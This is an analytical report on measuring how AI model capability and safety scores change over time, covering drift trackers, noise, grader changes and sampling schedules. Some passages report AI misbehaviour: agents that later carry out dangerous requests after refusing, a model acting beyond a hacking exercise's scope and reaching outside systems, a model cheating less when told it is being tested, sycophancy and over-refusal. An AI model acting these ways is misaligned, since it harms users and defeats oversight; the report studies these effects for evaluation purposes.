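The likelihood that chance explains the fall depends on how precisely the baseline was measured. Thirty days of 50 tasks give 1,500 attempts, whose average has a standard error of 1.3 points by the simple formula. If the baseline were known exactly, a four-point fall would be 3.1 standard errors. If the baseline came from a single week of runs, it would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and the fall would be 1.4 standard errors of the difference. MarginLab's rule seems to have allowed for the error in only one of the two numbers. However, the simple formula overstates the noise when the same tasks are run repeatedly. Telling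 whether the fall was real would require a question-by-question comparison that includes the errors of both periods.

A larger test would be expensive. One of the creators of SWE-bench, on which MarginLab's test is modelled, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which is 30 to 60 times as many attempts as MarginLab's 50 a day. MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, so the recommended test would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab ran its own test on a $200-a-month subscription instead.

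### LiveNerf's test of Opus 5.5

LiveNerf, an open-source project, tried to get more information from fewer questions. NinjaHawk (2026) reports in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* that the project began on September 24, two and a half days after the model's launch. It first screened 2,336 questions from science, general-knowledge and mathematics tests, asking each one four times. Opus 5.5 answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt. It got roughly 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time, so those questions would have been little help in detecting a small change. The project kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and ran them every day along with 12 control questions.

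LiveNerf also fixed the prompts, the grading and the version of Claude Code it used to send the questions, and it set in advance a threshold for declaring a change. The average score was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither later window crossed the threshold. LiveNerf reports a minimum detectable effect of 6.6 points per window, so the model could have become a few points worse on this panel without the project detecting it.

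On an ordinary benchmark, a 6.6-point change on these questions would be diluted by the other questions. If only the 78 borderline questions were affected, the score on all 2,336 would fall by just 0.2 points. A real fault would probably affect some of the others too, but this dilution is why a selected panel can be useful even when its minimum detectable effect is large.

### Deliberate changes

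LiveNerf also made changes of known size to see whether its panel would register them. In two trials it reduced the reasoning effort from high to medium or low, and in a third it replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5. The table sets these next to the results from normal operation, with each accuracy change followed by its standard error. (The accuracy changes are LiveNerf's own estimates and differ slightly from a subtraction of the averages.)

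| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Days 11–20 against days 1–10 | +0.7 ± 1.8 | +3% |
| Days 21–30 against days 1–10 | −1.5 ± 1.8 | +1% |
| Medium effort against high | −4.2 ± 3.9 | −26% |
| Low effort against high | −8.3 ± 4.5 | −62% |
| Opus 5 against Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 | about −23% |

None of the three deliberate changes lowered accuracy by enough to meet the project's 99% confidence threshold. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 standard errors at low effort, even though that setting cut the amount of text by more than half. The trials used fewer answers than a normal ten-day window, so the daily series can detect smaller falls than the trials could. But if medium effort truly lowers accuracy by 4.2 points, a window with a standard error of 1.8 points would cross the threshold only about 40% of the time.

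The number of output tokens was much more informative. In normal operation, the median stayed within 3% of its starting value, while even the smallest deliberate change shifted it by more than 20%. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not secretly reduce the effort behind the "high" setting by a similar amount. It is weaker evidence against other changes, since a fault could make answers worse without making them shorter.

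NinjaHawk acknowledges that LiveNerf couldn't tell Opus 5 from Opus 5.5 by accuracy, and says that a project with this limitation shouldn't be used to claim that no such swap has happened. LiveNerf's question selection may have contributed to the failure. A newer model is often better because it reliably solves problems that the older one sometimes fails. Opus 5.5 would always get those problems right, so the screening would have removed them from the panel. To also catch a swap to an older model, a tracker could add questions on which the two models are known to differ.

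Searching for borderline questions also tends to turn up faulty ones, because a capable model may answer a question inconsistently when the official answer is wrong. In a review of 80 questions, including two that the project later dropped, eight answer keys looked wrong and about 30 questions were ambiguous.

Wrong answer keys make a panel less sensitive, because a model that gets worse may give the mistaken official answer more often and gain points. If all eight faulty questions stayed in the panel and their scores rose by as much as scores on the other 70 fell, a real 5-point fall in accuracy would appear as a fall of about 4 points. LiveNerf kept the questions so that the panel would stay the same throughout, and added a separate analysis to check their effect.

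### GardenBench's changing rankings

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models but tests each one much less. It reports results for 16 models between August 17 and 31, 2026. The test has about 100 everyday tasks in 11 groups, such as identifying birds, reading transit maps and decoding ciphers. A complete run costs less than $50. Every model's scores changed from day to day, and sometimes the ranking did too. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of GPT-5.5 on August 17 but behind it on August 23 and 26. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

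The data can't support that suggestion, because GardenBench did not repeat its tests on the same day and so has no estimate of its noise floor. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. If neither model changed and each daily score had a noise floor of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between them would be 2.8 points, and GPT-5.5 would score higher on about 36% of days. Two models this close would therefore be expected to trade places at the top of the ranking even if neither changed.

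The test schedule makes the rankings even harder to interpret. To save money, GardenBench tested 11 models daily, three weekly and two "bi-weekly". GPT-5.5 was on the weekly schedule, so unless the project departed from its plan, the model can't have had new results on all three of August 17, 23 and 26, and at least one of these comparisons probably used an older score. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 also traded places repeatedly from August 24, but only Sonnet 5 was tested daily. They would trade places in this way if Sonnet 5's daily score moved above and below Fable 5's last result, even without a new test of Fable 5.

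DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash had the largest swings. They can't process images, so they took only the four text groups, with 35 questions in total. The overall score is the average of the group scores, and one of those four groups has only five questions. One changed answer in that group moves a DeepSeek model's overall score by 5 points, but moves the score of a model that takes all 11 groups by only 1.8 points. The larger swings may therefore be due more to the number of questions than to the DeepSeek models themselves.

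Some of the task scores also depend on things other than the model. GardenBench counts an answer as wrong if it takes over five minutes, so a slow server could lower a model's score. Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit 8% of the time. The correct answer to another question is the current date, so it is different in every run.

An earlier trial gave more reason to suspect that a change to a model had affected its score. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly from July 26 to July 27, and on July 29 OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The change could explain the drop, but so could normal variation between runs. Repeating the test several times on July 27 would have shown whether the drop was larger than that variation.

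*When LLMs get significantly worse* proposes a formal test that companies can use, after making a model cheaper to run, to judge whether a fall in accuracy is evidence of degradation or just noise. GardenBench could use a similar test if it recorded repeated answers to each question. A second run on some days would cost at most $50 per extra run.

### An alarm for gradual decline

*AI drift detection*, from the public monitoring site AI Stupid Level, describes separate tests of coding, reasoning and tool use for 25 models. The site runs the coding tasks every four hours and the others once a day. For each kind of test, it applies the Page-Hinkley test to the daily median scores. This method from industrial quality control adds up small shortfalls and raises an alarm when the total passes a set threshold.

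Each day, the method adds this amount to a running total:

average score so far − today's score − 0.01

Random ups and downs mostly cancel, and the 0.01 stops very small shortfalls from accumulating. The alarm goes off when the total has risen more than 0.30 above its lowest point. (For tool use the limit is 0.50, and the total has to stay above it for three daily runs.) If these constants apply to scores between 0 and 1, a lasting fall of 5 points adds 0.04 a day and triggers the alarm after eight days. A fall of 10 points triggers it after four days, and a fall of one point never does. In practice the alarm takes somewhat longer, because the average also drifts down as low scores come in.

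Eight days is too long to wait to detect a sudden fault, so the site also runs two short tasks every hour. It raises an alarm if the score over the last 6 or 24 hours is at least 12 points below that of the previous week and the difference is significant at the 1% level. The site tested this check by inserting 22 artificial drops from 100 to 50 into its past data. The check detected all of them, typically after four hours.

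On November 8, 2026, none of the 75 slower detectors had raised an alarm, and no model was below its recent baseline. This is evidence against large, lasting declines at that time. It provides little evidence about improvements, because the detectors respond only to falling scores, or about earlier periods, because AI Stupid Level restarts a detector whenever it changes the test.

### What each design could have caught

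To help compare the projects' results, the table gives rough estimates of the smallest change each project would probably have found. It covers both lasting changes and faults that disappear after three days. The estimates come from the error formulas given earlier, except for LiveNerf's own figure of 6.6 points and the alarm rules of AI Stupid Level.

| Project | Lasting change | Three-day fault |
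|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | About 5 points on primes, 28 on code | Not designed to find one |
| Tu and colleagues | About 0.15 points of word overlap | About 0.4 points of word overlap |
| MarginLab | About 4 points over a month, with an exact baseline | About 17 points on each day |
| LiveNerf | 6.6 points over ten days | About 22 points on each day |
| GardenBench | Unknown without a noise floor | Unknown without a noise floor |
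| AI Stupid Level | 5 points in about eight days | About 11 to 12 points on each day |

Points are not comparable across rows. The word-overlap score is extremely sensitive, but it responds to changes in style as readily as to changes in quality. A change in a model that moves its score on LiveNerf's borderline questions by 6.6 points might be too small to detect on MarginLab's coding tasks. MarginLab's estimates are probably too high because they use the simple formula.

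How a test accesses the model matters as much as the number of questions. MarginLab tested whatever version of Claude Code was current, so it could in principle detect a bad update to the product, but it could not distinguish that from a change in the model. LiveNerf used a pinned version, so updates to the program did not affect its results, but it would probably have missed most faults that those updates introduced. Chen and colleagues and GardenBench used APIs, so they could not have detected such updates.

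These designs can miss a short-lived loss, such as the one from the length limit that Anthropic imposed on Claude Code for four days in April 2026. Anthropic measured a 3% drop in one of its evaluations. If scores on MarginLab's tasks had also fallen by three points during those four days, the monthly average would have fallen by 0.4 points, about a tenth of the smallest change the tracker could detect. A test through the API would have measured no loss.

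## How do safety scores move over time?

Safety tests have the same noise and harness problems as capability tests, and a few more. Providers put filters around their models and patch attacks once they learn about them. A person or a program has to judge which answers are harmful, and that judgement can shift. In many tests, harmful answers are so rare that even a doubling in their rate is hard to detect.

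### More refusals do not necessarily mean more safety

A refusal rate is easy to collect, since a program can search the answers for typical refusal phrases, but it can change without a matching change in harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured both, for models on their own and inside agent programs for scientific work. When the testers sent harmful prompts straight to GPT-6 Luna, it explicitly refused 46.0% of them and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. Inside a program called DrugAgent, it explicitly refused only 8.7%. To someone who tracked only refusals, the model would have seemed much less safe there, yet its rate of harmful answers was 1.3%. The difference in harmful answers is only about two in 150, which could easily be chance.

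Under an automated attack, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 80% to 6% inside another program, ChemToolAgent, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 60%. A falling refusal rate is therefore a good reason to check for harmful answers, but it can't replace that check.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that first refused a dangerous request carried it out later in the same interaction. GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of attempts, but later carried out the request in more than a quarter of those cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after 47% of its initial refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 after 8%. A test that stops after the first answer would count all of these refusals as safe.

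*SAGE* (2025) tested models in conversations of different lengths. When the limit went from five turns to seven, the Phi-3 family's refusals rose from 19.1% to 24.6% and its unsafe answers from 6.6% to 11.5%. The models managed to refuse early in a conversation but not in later turns.

A provider that makes its model more cautious may raise the refusal rate on harmless prompts as well as dangerous ones. The test suite *aiXamine* (2025) gives the harmless example "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Similarly, GPT-4 became harder to jailbreak in 2023 and also stopped answering most opinion questions.

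### Filters, patches and old attacks

A filter reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If a filter checks the answers, a user receives a harmful one only when the model writes it and the filter misses it, so

harmful answers delivered = harmful answers written × share the filter misses

Suppose a model writes harmful answers to 10% of the prompts in a test, and the provider's filter misses one in ten of those answers. The measured rate of harmful answers is then 1%. If the provider loosens the filter so that it misses two in ten, the measured rate doubles to 2%, although the model behaves as before. This can happen even with a pinned snapshot, because Anthropic promises not to change a pinned model but can still change the safety classifiers around it.

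Testers sometimes switch the filters off to study the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This figure isn't comparable with one from a later test that has the safeguards switched on, because the safeguards alone could account for any fall.

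Patching causes a different problem because it makes known attacks a worse measure of safety over time. According to a UK government factsheet, AI companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Suppose 20 of the 100 attacks in a panel work in January, and the provider blocks 15 of them by July. The panel's success rate falls from 20% to 5%, but attackers who write new prompts might still succeed as often as they did in January.

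AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government reported that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, but that every system tested was still vulnerable. This measure stays useful for longer than a fixed panel because the experts look for a new weakness each time, although changes in their skill and tools can also affect the result.

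An evaluator can keep the old panel and add a fresh, unpublished set of attacks on each date. The fresh set may be easier or harder than the last one, so it helps to run every set on an unchanged open-weight model. If that model also does better on the new set, the new attacks are probably weaker.

A model may also behave better when it believes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%.

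### When the grader changes

A safety score can change even if nobody runs the model again. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* with Perspective API, a hosted service that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Researchers often use it to measure how toxic a model's output is.

In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues used the then-current version of the service to rescore the stored outputs of 37 models from HELM. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of outputs that the service rates above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This share changed for 13 models, but 24 models changed rank, because a model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic.

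HELM had been running for only about six months. It had scored each model when that model joined the benchmark, so the older entries came from an older version of the grader, and readers had in effect been comparing models scored by different versions of the grader. The scores of the newest models didn't change.

Over longer periods the shift was much larger. When RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of text fragments, came out in 2020, Perspective rated 21,744 of its prompts as toxic. In February 2023, it rated only 11,676 as toxic. A researcher who compared a new model's score with one published in 2020 could have credited the model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the size of the changes.

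They recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores have changed. Someone who tracks one endpoint can do the same with its stored answers, without sending new requests to the model.

### No failures in 100 attempts

Many safety tests end without a single failure. Suppose a model acts unsafely with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

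(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under the statistical rule of three, a model with no failures in 100 trials could still fail 3% of the time, which would mean 30,000 unsafe answers in a million similar requests. An evaluator who wants to show that the rate is below one in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

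Changes are even harder to establish. Suppose a model fails none of 100 trials in March and three of 100 in June. If nothing changed, each failure was equally likely to occur in either month, so the chance that all three would occur in the same month is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. With five failures the chance is 6%, and with six it is 3%. After a perfect score in March, June's observed failure rate must therefore reach 6% before the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

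Some unsafe acts are far rarer than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or one in 47,000. At that rate, an outsider who ran 1,000 trials would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one.

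The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's first search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, from a much wider range of sources, found no other cases as serious.

All four cases happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet. This is a problem for the rule of three, which assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations one cares about. Thousands of incident-free trials in other setups would have given little reassurance about this one. For the same reason, ten prompts repeated ten times each provide much less evidence than 100 different prompts.

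### Safety scores across model versions

The broadest recent evidence on how safety-related scores change comes from *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested three successive generations of each of four open-weight release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering truthfulness, social bias and safety, and averaged the results over three prompt templates. Comparing each generation with the next on each benchmark gave 40 changes in score.

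The average size of a change, ignoring its direction, was 8.00 points. Fan and colleagues estimated how much change chance might produce by pooling each benchmark's results across the three generations of a line and drawing simulated scores from the common rate. The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points. Of the 40 real changes, 19 (47.5%) were downward, so a newer version was almost as likely to score worse as better.

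Two of the benchmarks concern safety. ToxiGen is about hateful statements, and XSTest contains both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look unsafe. Scores on these two changed by 6.4 points on average, and 7 of the 16 changes were decreases.

| Release line | ToxiGen variant, three generations (%) | XSTest variant, three generations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 47.3 → 56.8 → 69.8 | 51.6 → 65.2 → 74.7 |
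| Qwen | 71.3 → 66.0 → 61.7 | 74.2 → 65.5 → 63.7 |
| Mistral | 68.2 → 63.0 → 69.5 | 73.5 → 70.2 → 70.6 |
| Gemma | 62.7 → 68.3 → 69.8 | 64.2 → 77.8 → 77.0 |

On both tests, Yi's safety scores improved with each new version while Qwen's got worse, so the newest version of a model is not always the safest.

Fan and colleagues present the 2.22 points as a reference scale rather than a formal significance test, because their simulation does not account for every model having answered the same questions. But the models ran on fixed weights and always chose the most probable token, so a second run should have given nearly the same scores. The changes are therefore almost certainly real for these 200 questions, but it is unknown whether they would be as large on another 200.

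The study has narrower implications for hosted models. It included none of them, and because it compared different model versions, it can't show drift in a single endpoint. Every model had at most 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), far fewer than the leading hosted models are thought to have. Four of the five benchmarks were altered versions. In particular, the safety tests compared a yes-or-no answer with a label derived by rule, so they didn't directly measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The study does support warning users of an alias that the old safety scores may no longer apply when the provider moves the name to a new version.

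Unlike Fan and colleagues, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found that refusals and harmful answers changed little across generations of Llama and Qwen on ToxiGen, and concluded that one version is reasonably representative of its family. The results may differ because of the scoring, since this paper looked at whether models refused or complied, while Fan and colleagues marked answers as correct or incorrect. Neither study covered many generations, and the differences between Llama and Qwen in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* were not statistically significant. An evaluator would be unwise to skip a retest because of that paper's conclusion.

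### Hosted models tested twice

Little public data seems to exist for 2025 and 2026 from repeated safety tests of a single hosted endpoint. OpenAI's scores for successive updates of GPT-5.5 Instant are among the closest to this, but they come from the developer and cover only three versions. Those scores improved on gore and got worse on hate.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), an outside study, used hosted models but again compared successive versions. Ford and colleagues sent 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. People rated how harmful each answer was. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that produced any harmful content.

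The published rates are inconsistent with the published changes. Each rate in the table is the average of the figures for prompts with and without images.

| Models | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change from these rates, in points | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 5.5% | 26.8% | +21 | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | below 3% | 19–20% | at least +16 | +10% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 67.5% | 55% | −12.5 | −7% |
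| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 34% | 34.5% | +0.5 | −5% |

In both versions of the result, GPT and Claude became more vulnerable and Pixtral became less vulnerable. The sizes of the changes are unreliable, and for Qwen even the direction is in doubt. The raters are another possible source of error, because 17 people rated the first set of answers and 12 rated the second. Ford and colleagues' main statistical model accounts for some raters being stricter than others, but the simple success rates apparently do not.

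The newer GPT and Claude models also refused much less often. Ford and colleagues' scale gives a flat refusal the same rating as a helpful and harmless answer, so an older model could get an excellent score mainly by refusing. A successor that tries to answer more of the prompts has more chances to write something harmful. The rise may be a real loss of safety, but it could come with more useful answers to the same prompts, and a single harm score can't distinguish between the two.

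### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes a model's behaviour changes in a way that nobody was scoring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI considered this a safety concern because it could affect users' mental health and emotional dependence.

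The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of capability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking help to do harm, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

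The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it started going back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, ChatGPT users had therefore used the new model with its original prompt, the new model with a revised prompt, and then the old model again.

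An outside evaluator with a standard panel of harmful requests would probably have found nothing unusual, even on the worst day. To catch the change, the evaluator would have needed results from before April 24 and a test such as one where a user describes a bad plan and the score depends on whether the model objects. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so outsiders had no particular reason to run extra tests that week.

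### Grok's instructions in 2025

Three incidents with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came from changes to its instructions. In February 2025, users noticed a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had joined from OpenAI. Users could find the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it after they pointed it out.

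On May 14, Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The behaviour stopped within a few hours. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's normal review, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). The company promised to publish its prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock.

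The third incident, in July, led to antisemitic posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had unexpectedly added outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. According to xAI's statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the update made Grok susceptible to the content of other users' posts, including extremist ones, and the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

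Evaluators who sent their own prompts to a Grok model through an API would probably have seen none of this. A test of the bot on X might also have missed the July fault, because the fault depended on the posts that Grok was reading, and stand-alone test questions don't include any. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a deliberate edit like the one in February, but it helps less when faulty software adds instructions that aren't in the published text.

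## What can be said about the time between two readings?

The faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for 16 hours. Someone who tested the bot once a month would probably have had normal readings before and after it, and a chart connecting the two points would show a level line through those 16 hours.

Two equal readings do not show that the score stayed level between them. Suppose an endpoint scores 75% on two dates 90 days apart, with the same evaluator, harness and panel, and that chance error is negligible. At least three histories pass through both points:

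- The provider changed nothing, and the true score was 75% throughout.
- A fault lowered the score to 65% on day 20, and the provider fixed it on day 41. The average over the whole period was 72.7%.
- A new version raised the score to 79% on day 30, and a lower default reasoning effort brought it back to 75% on day 75. The average was 77%.

The equal readings are evidence against a lasting fall, which would have lowered the second reading. But they can't distinguish the first history from the second, because a fault that starts and ends between the two dates affects neither reading.

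Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video, seems to have had something like the second history. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed reviewers' scores for 2,611 of its interviews, which came in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The estimated rate of critical failures, mostly sound and picture out of sync, was 2.8% at the start, peaked at 6.3%, and was down to 2.5% on August 10. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would have missed the rise. The agent may not be responsible for all of it, because a recording bug may have caused some of the failures and the mix of applicants also changed.

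Two unequal readings don't establish a gradual change between them either. In Tu and colleagues' daily tests of `gpt-3.5-turbo` in 2023, the word-overlap score averaged 0.282 in mid-March and 0.246 in July. A straight line from March 10 to July 10 gives an estimate of 0.264 for May 10. The actual average around that date was 0.296, because the score rose in late March and did not fall until the end of June. The estimate is off by 0.032, almost as much as the 0.036 difference between the two readings.

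Other repeated tests provide little evidence that scores change gradually. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues saw no consistent upward or downward trend for any of their 16 models, although noise could easily hide a slow trend in two weeks of scores.

### The chance of catching a temporary fault

Suppose a fault lasts *d* days, an evaluator tests every *T* days, and the fault is equally likely to start at any point in the schedule. The wait until the next test is then equally likely to be any length from 0 to *T* days. The test falls inside the fault if the wait is shorter than *d*, so

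chance that a reading falls inside the fault = *d* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

The evaluator also has to notice the fault. With the panel of 100 questions from earlier, run once on each date, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 2.2 points. A fault that lowers the score by 5 points would therefore produce a statistically significant fall, at the usual 5% level, about 61% of the time. The table gives the chance that a reading falls during a fault multiplied by the chance that the evaluator notices it, for faults that last as long as the three problems Anthropic found in Claude Code in spring 2026.

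| Length of fault | Reading falls inside (tests every 30 days) | Evaluator detects it | Reading falls inside (tests every 90 days) | Evaluator detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 13% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| 15 days | 50% | 30% | 17% | 10% |
| 34 days | 100% | 61% | 38% | 23% |

The chances of detecting the actual problems were often lower. Most automated tests would have missed the 15-day bug even if they had run every day, because they rarely leave a session idle for over an hour. If the four-day length limit had lowered the panel's score by three points, a monthly tester would have had about a 4% chance of detecting it. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on March 1 and May 1 would have missed all three problems.

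Frequent testing makes sure that some readings happen during a fault, but averaging them with other readings can hide the fault. In NinjaHawk's daily tests of Opus 5.5, a 5-point drop lasting four days would have lowered a ten-day average by 2 points, and the average would have crossed the project's threshold only about 7% of the time.

How an evaluator spreads a fixed number of runs over time therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the evaluator can do 12 runs of the 100-question panel per quarter and already has a precise baseline. They set the alarm threshold so that an unchanged model causes a false alarm in 5% of quarters. The fault lasts 15 days and lowers the score by 5 points.

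| Schedule | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 runs on one day | 17% |
| 4 runs every 30 days | 50% |
| 1 run every 7.5 days | About 85% |

The first schedule gives a very precise score for one day, but the fault is usually absent that day. The last schedule gives noisy scores, but two of them are always taken during the fault. It also measures lasting changes almost as precisely as the first, because the evaluator can average the runs afterwards.

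Even a long series of normal readings can miss short faults. If a model is faulty for a share *f* of the time, and the faults are short and scattered, the chance that 12 monthly readings all miss them is (1 − *f*)¹². This chance falls to 5% when *f* is 22%. A year of normal monthly readings is therefore compatible with about 80 days of faults, even if the test detects every fault present during a reading.

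### What a random walk adds

A statistical model can quantify the uncertainty between readings. The simplest is a random walk, in which the true score moves up or down by a random amount each day. If the daily movements are independent and have a standard deviation of σ points, their variances add, so after *t* days the score has a variance of σ²*t* around its starting value and a standard deviation of σ√*t*. The unit of σ is therefore points per square-root day.

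A second reading after *T* days reduces the uncertainty in between, because the same reasoning works backwards from that date. On day *t*, the first reading gives an estimate with variance σ²*t* and the second gives one with variance σ²(*T* − *t*). Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance puts the best guess on the straight line between the readings, with

variance on day *t* = σ² × *t* × (*T* − *t*) / *T*

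This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. Setting *t* to *T*/2 gives

standard deviation midway = σ × √*T* / 2

If σ is 1 point per square-root day and the readings are 90 days apart, the standard deviation of the score on the middle day is 4.7 points. If both readings are 75%, the 95% interval for that day is roughly 66% to 84%. Without the second reading, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points.

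More runs on the two test dates would hardly reduce the uncertainty midway between them. If each reading has a chance error of 1.6 points, that uncertainty is 4.9 points, and removing the chance error entirely would only lower it to 4.7. Adding test dates so that readings are 30 days apart would reduce it much more, to 2.7 points.

The result depends heavily on σ, and two readings are not enough to determine it. A σ of 1 is probably high for a pinned snapshot, since it implies that the score typically moves 19 points over a year.

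### Why the random walk misleads when faults come and go

A random walk assumes many small movements, while a typical fault is one large fall followed by one large recovery. Suppose a fault lowers the score by 10 points for 15 days, at a random time wholly between two readings 90 days apart. It covers the middle day with a probability of 15/75, or 20%. On that day, the two models make very different predictions:

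| True score on the middle day | Random walk, σ = 1 | One 15-day fault |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 point of both readings | 17% | 80% |
| At least 10 points lower | 2% | 20% |

The random walk predicts moderate movement that probably did not happen, and it underestimates the probability of the large fall by a factor of ten. Changing σ doesn't solve this, because a larger value would raise that probability but also predict even more movement on ordinary days.

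Zhang and Esposito encountered this problem with the interviewing agent. They fitted a random walk to an index of its quality, measured in standard deviations of the interview scores. Excluding changes across the firm's three logged software releases, they estimated that the index typically moved by 0.086 per week. At that rate, the uncertainty in the index would reach 0.20, the size of the largest change around a release, about five weeks after the last batch.

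The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.180 per week, and it came almost entirely from a single step in late May. Also allowing for that step reduced the estimated movement in the remaining weeks to zero, although the upper limit was still 0.151. The agent's quality had probably stayed much the same for weeks at a time and then jumped. The five-week figure is useful as a reminder that old evidence goes out of date, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular week.

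### Dating a change

If one reading is 78% and the next, 90 days later, is 72%, the fall could have happened on any day in between. Charts tend to imply more precise timing. A sloping line suggests that the decline began at the first reading, while a line that stays level until the next point suggests that the whole fall happened on the day of the second test. If the score fell in a single step, equally likely on any day, the best estimate of the date is the middle of the gap, with a standard error of *T*/√12, where *T* is the length of the gap. For a 90-day gap, that is 26 days.

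The score may also have changed in more than one step. OpenAI moved its alias `chat-latest` twice in the summer of 2026. Readings on June 1 and September 1 would show only the combined effect of the two moves, so a gain of five points followed by a loss of four would appear as a gain of one.

A long gap between readings usually contains several changes that could explain a fall in scores, so a provider's announcement during the gap may not identify the cause. In the interviewing study, the company that supplied the underlying models launched new versions on July 7 and 9, and the recruitment firm released its own update on July 16. Zhang and Esposito's batches were about two weeks apart, so they couldn't separate the effects of these updates.

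The largest jump in quality, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the firm's last logged release in April. An unlogged change, a delayed effect of that release or a different mix of applicants could explain it. If the firm had skipped the batches between May 21 and late July, it might well have attributed the jump to the July 16 update, which seems to have had almost no effect on the index.

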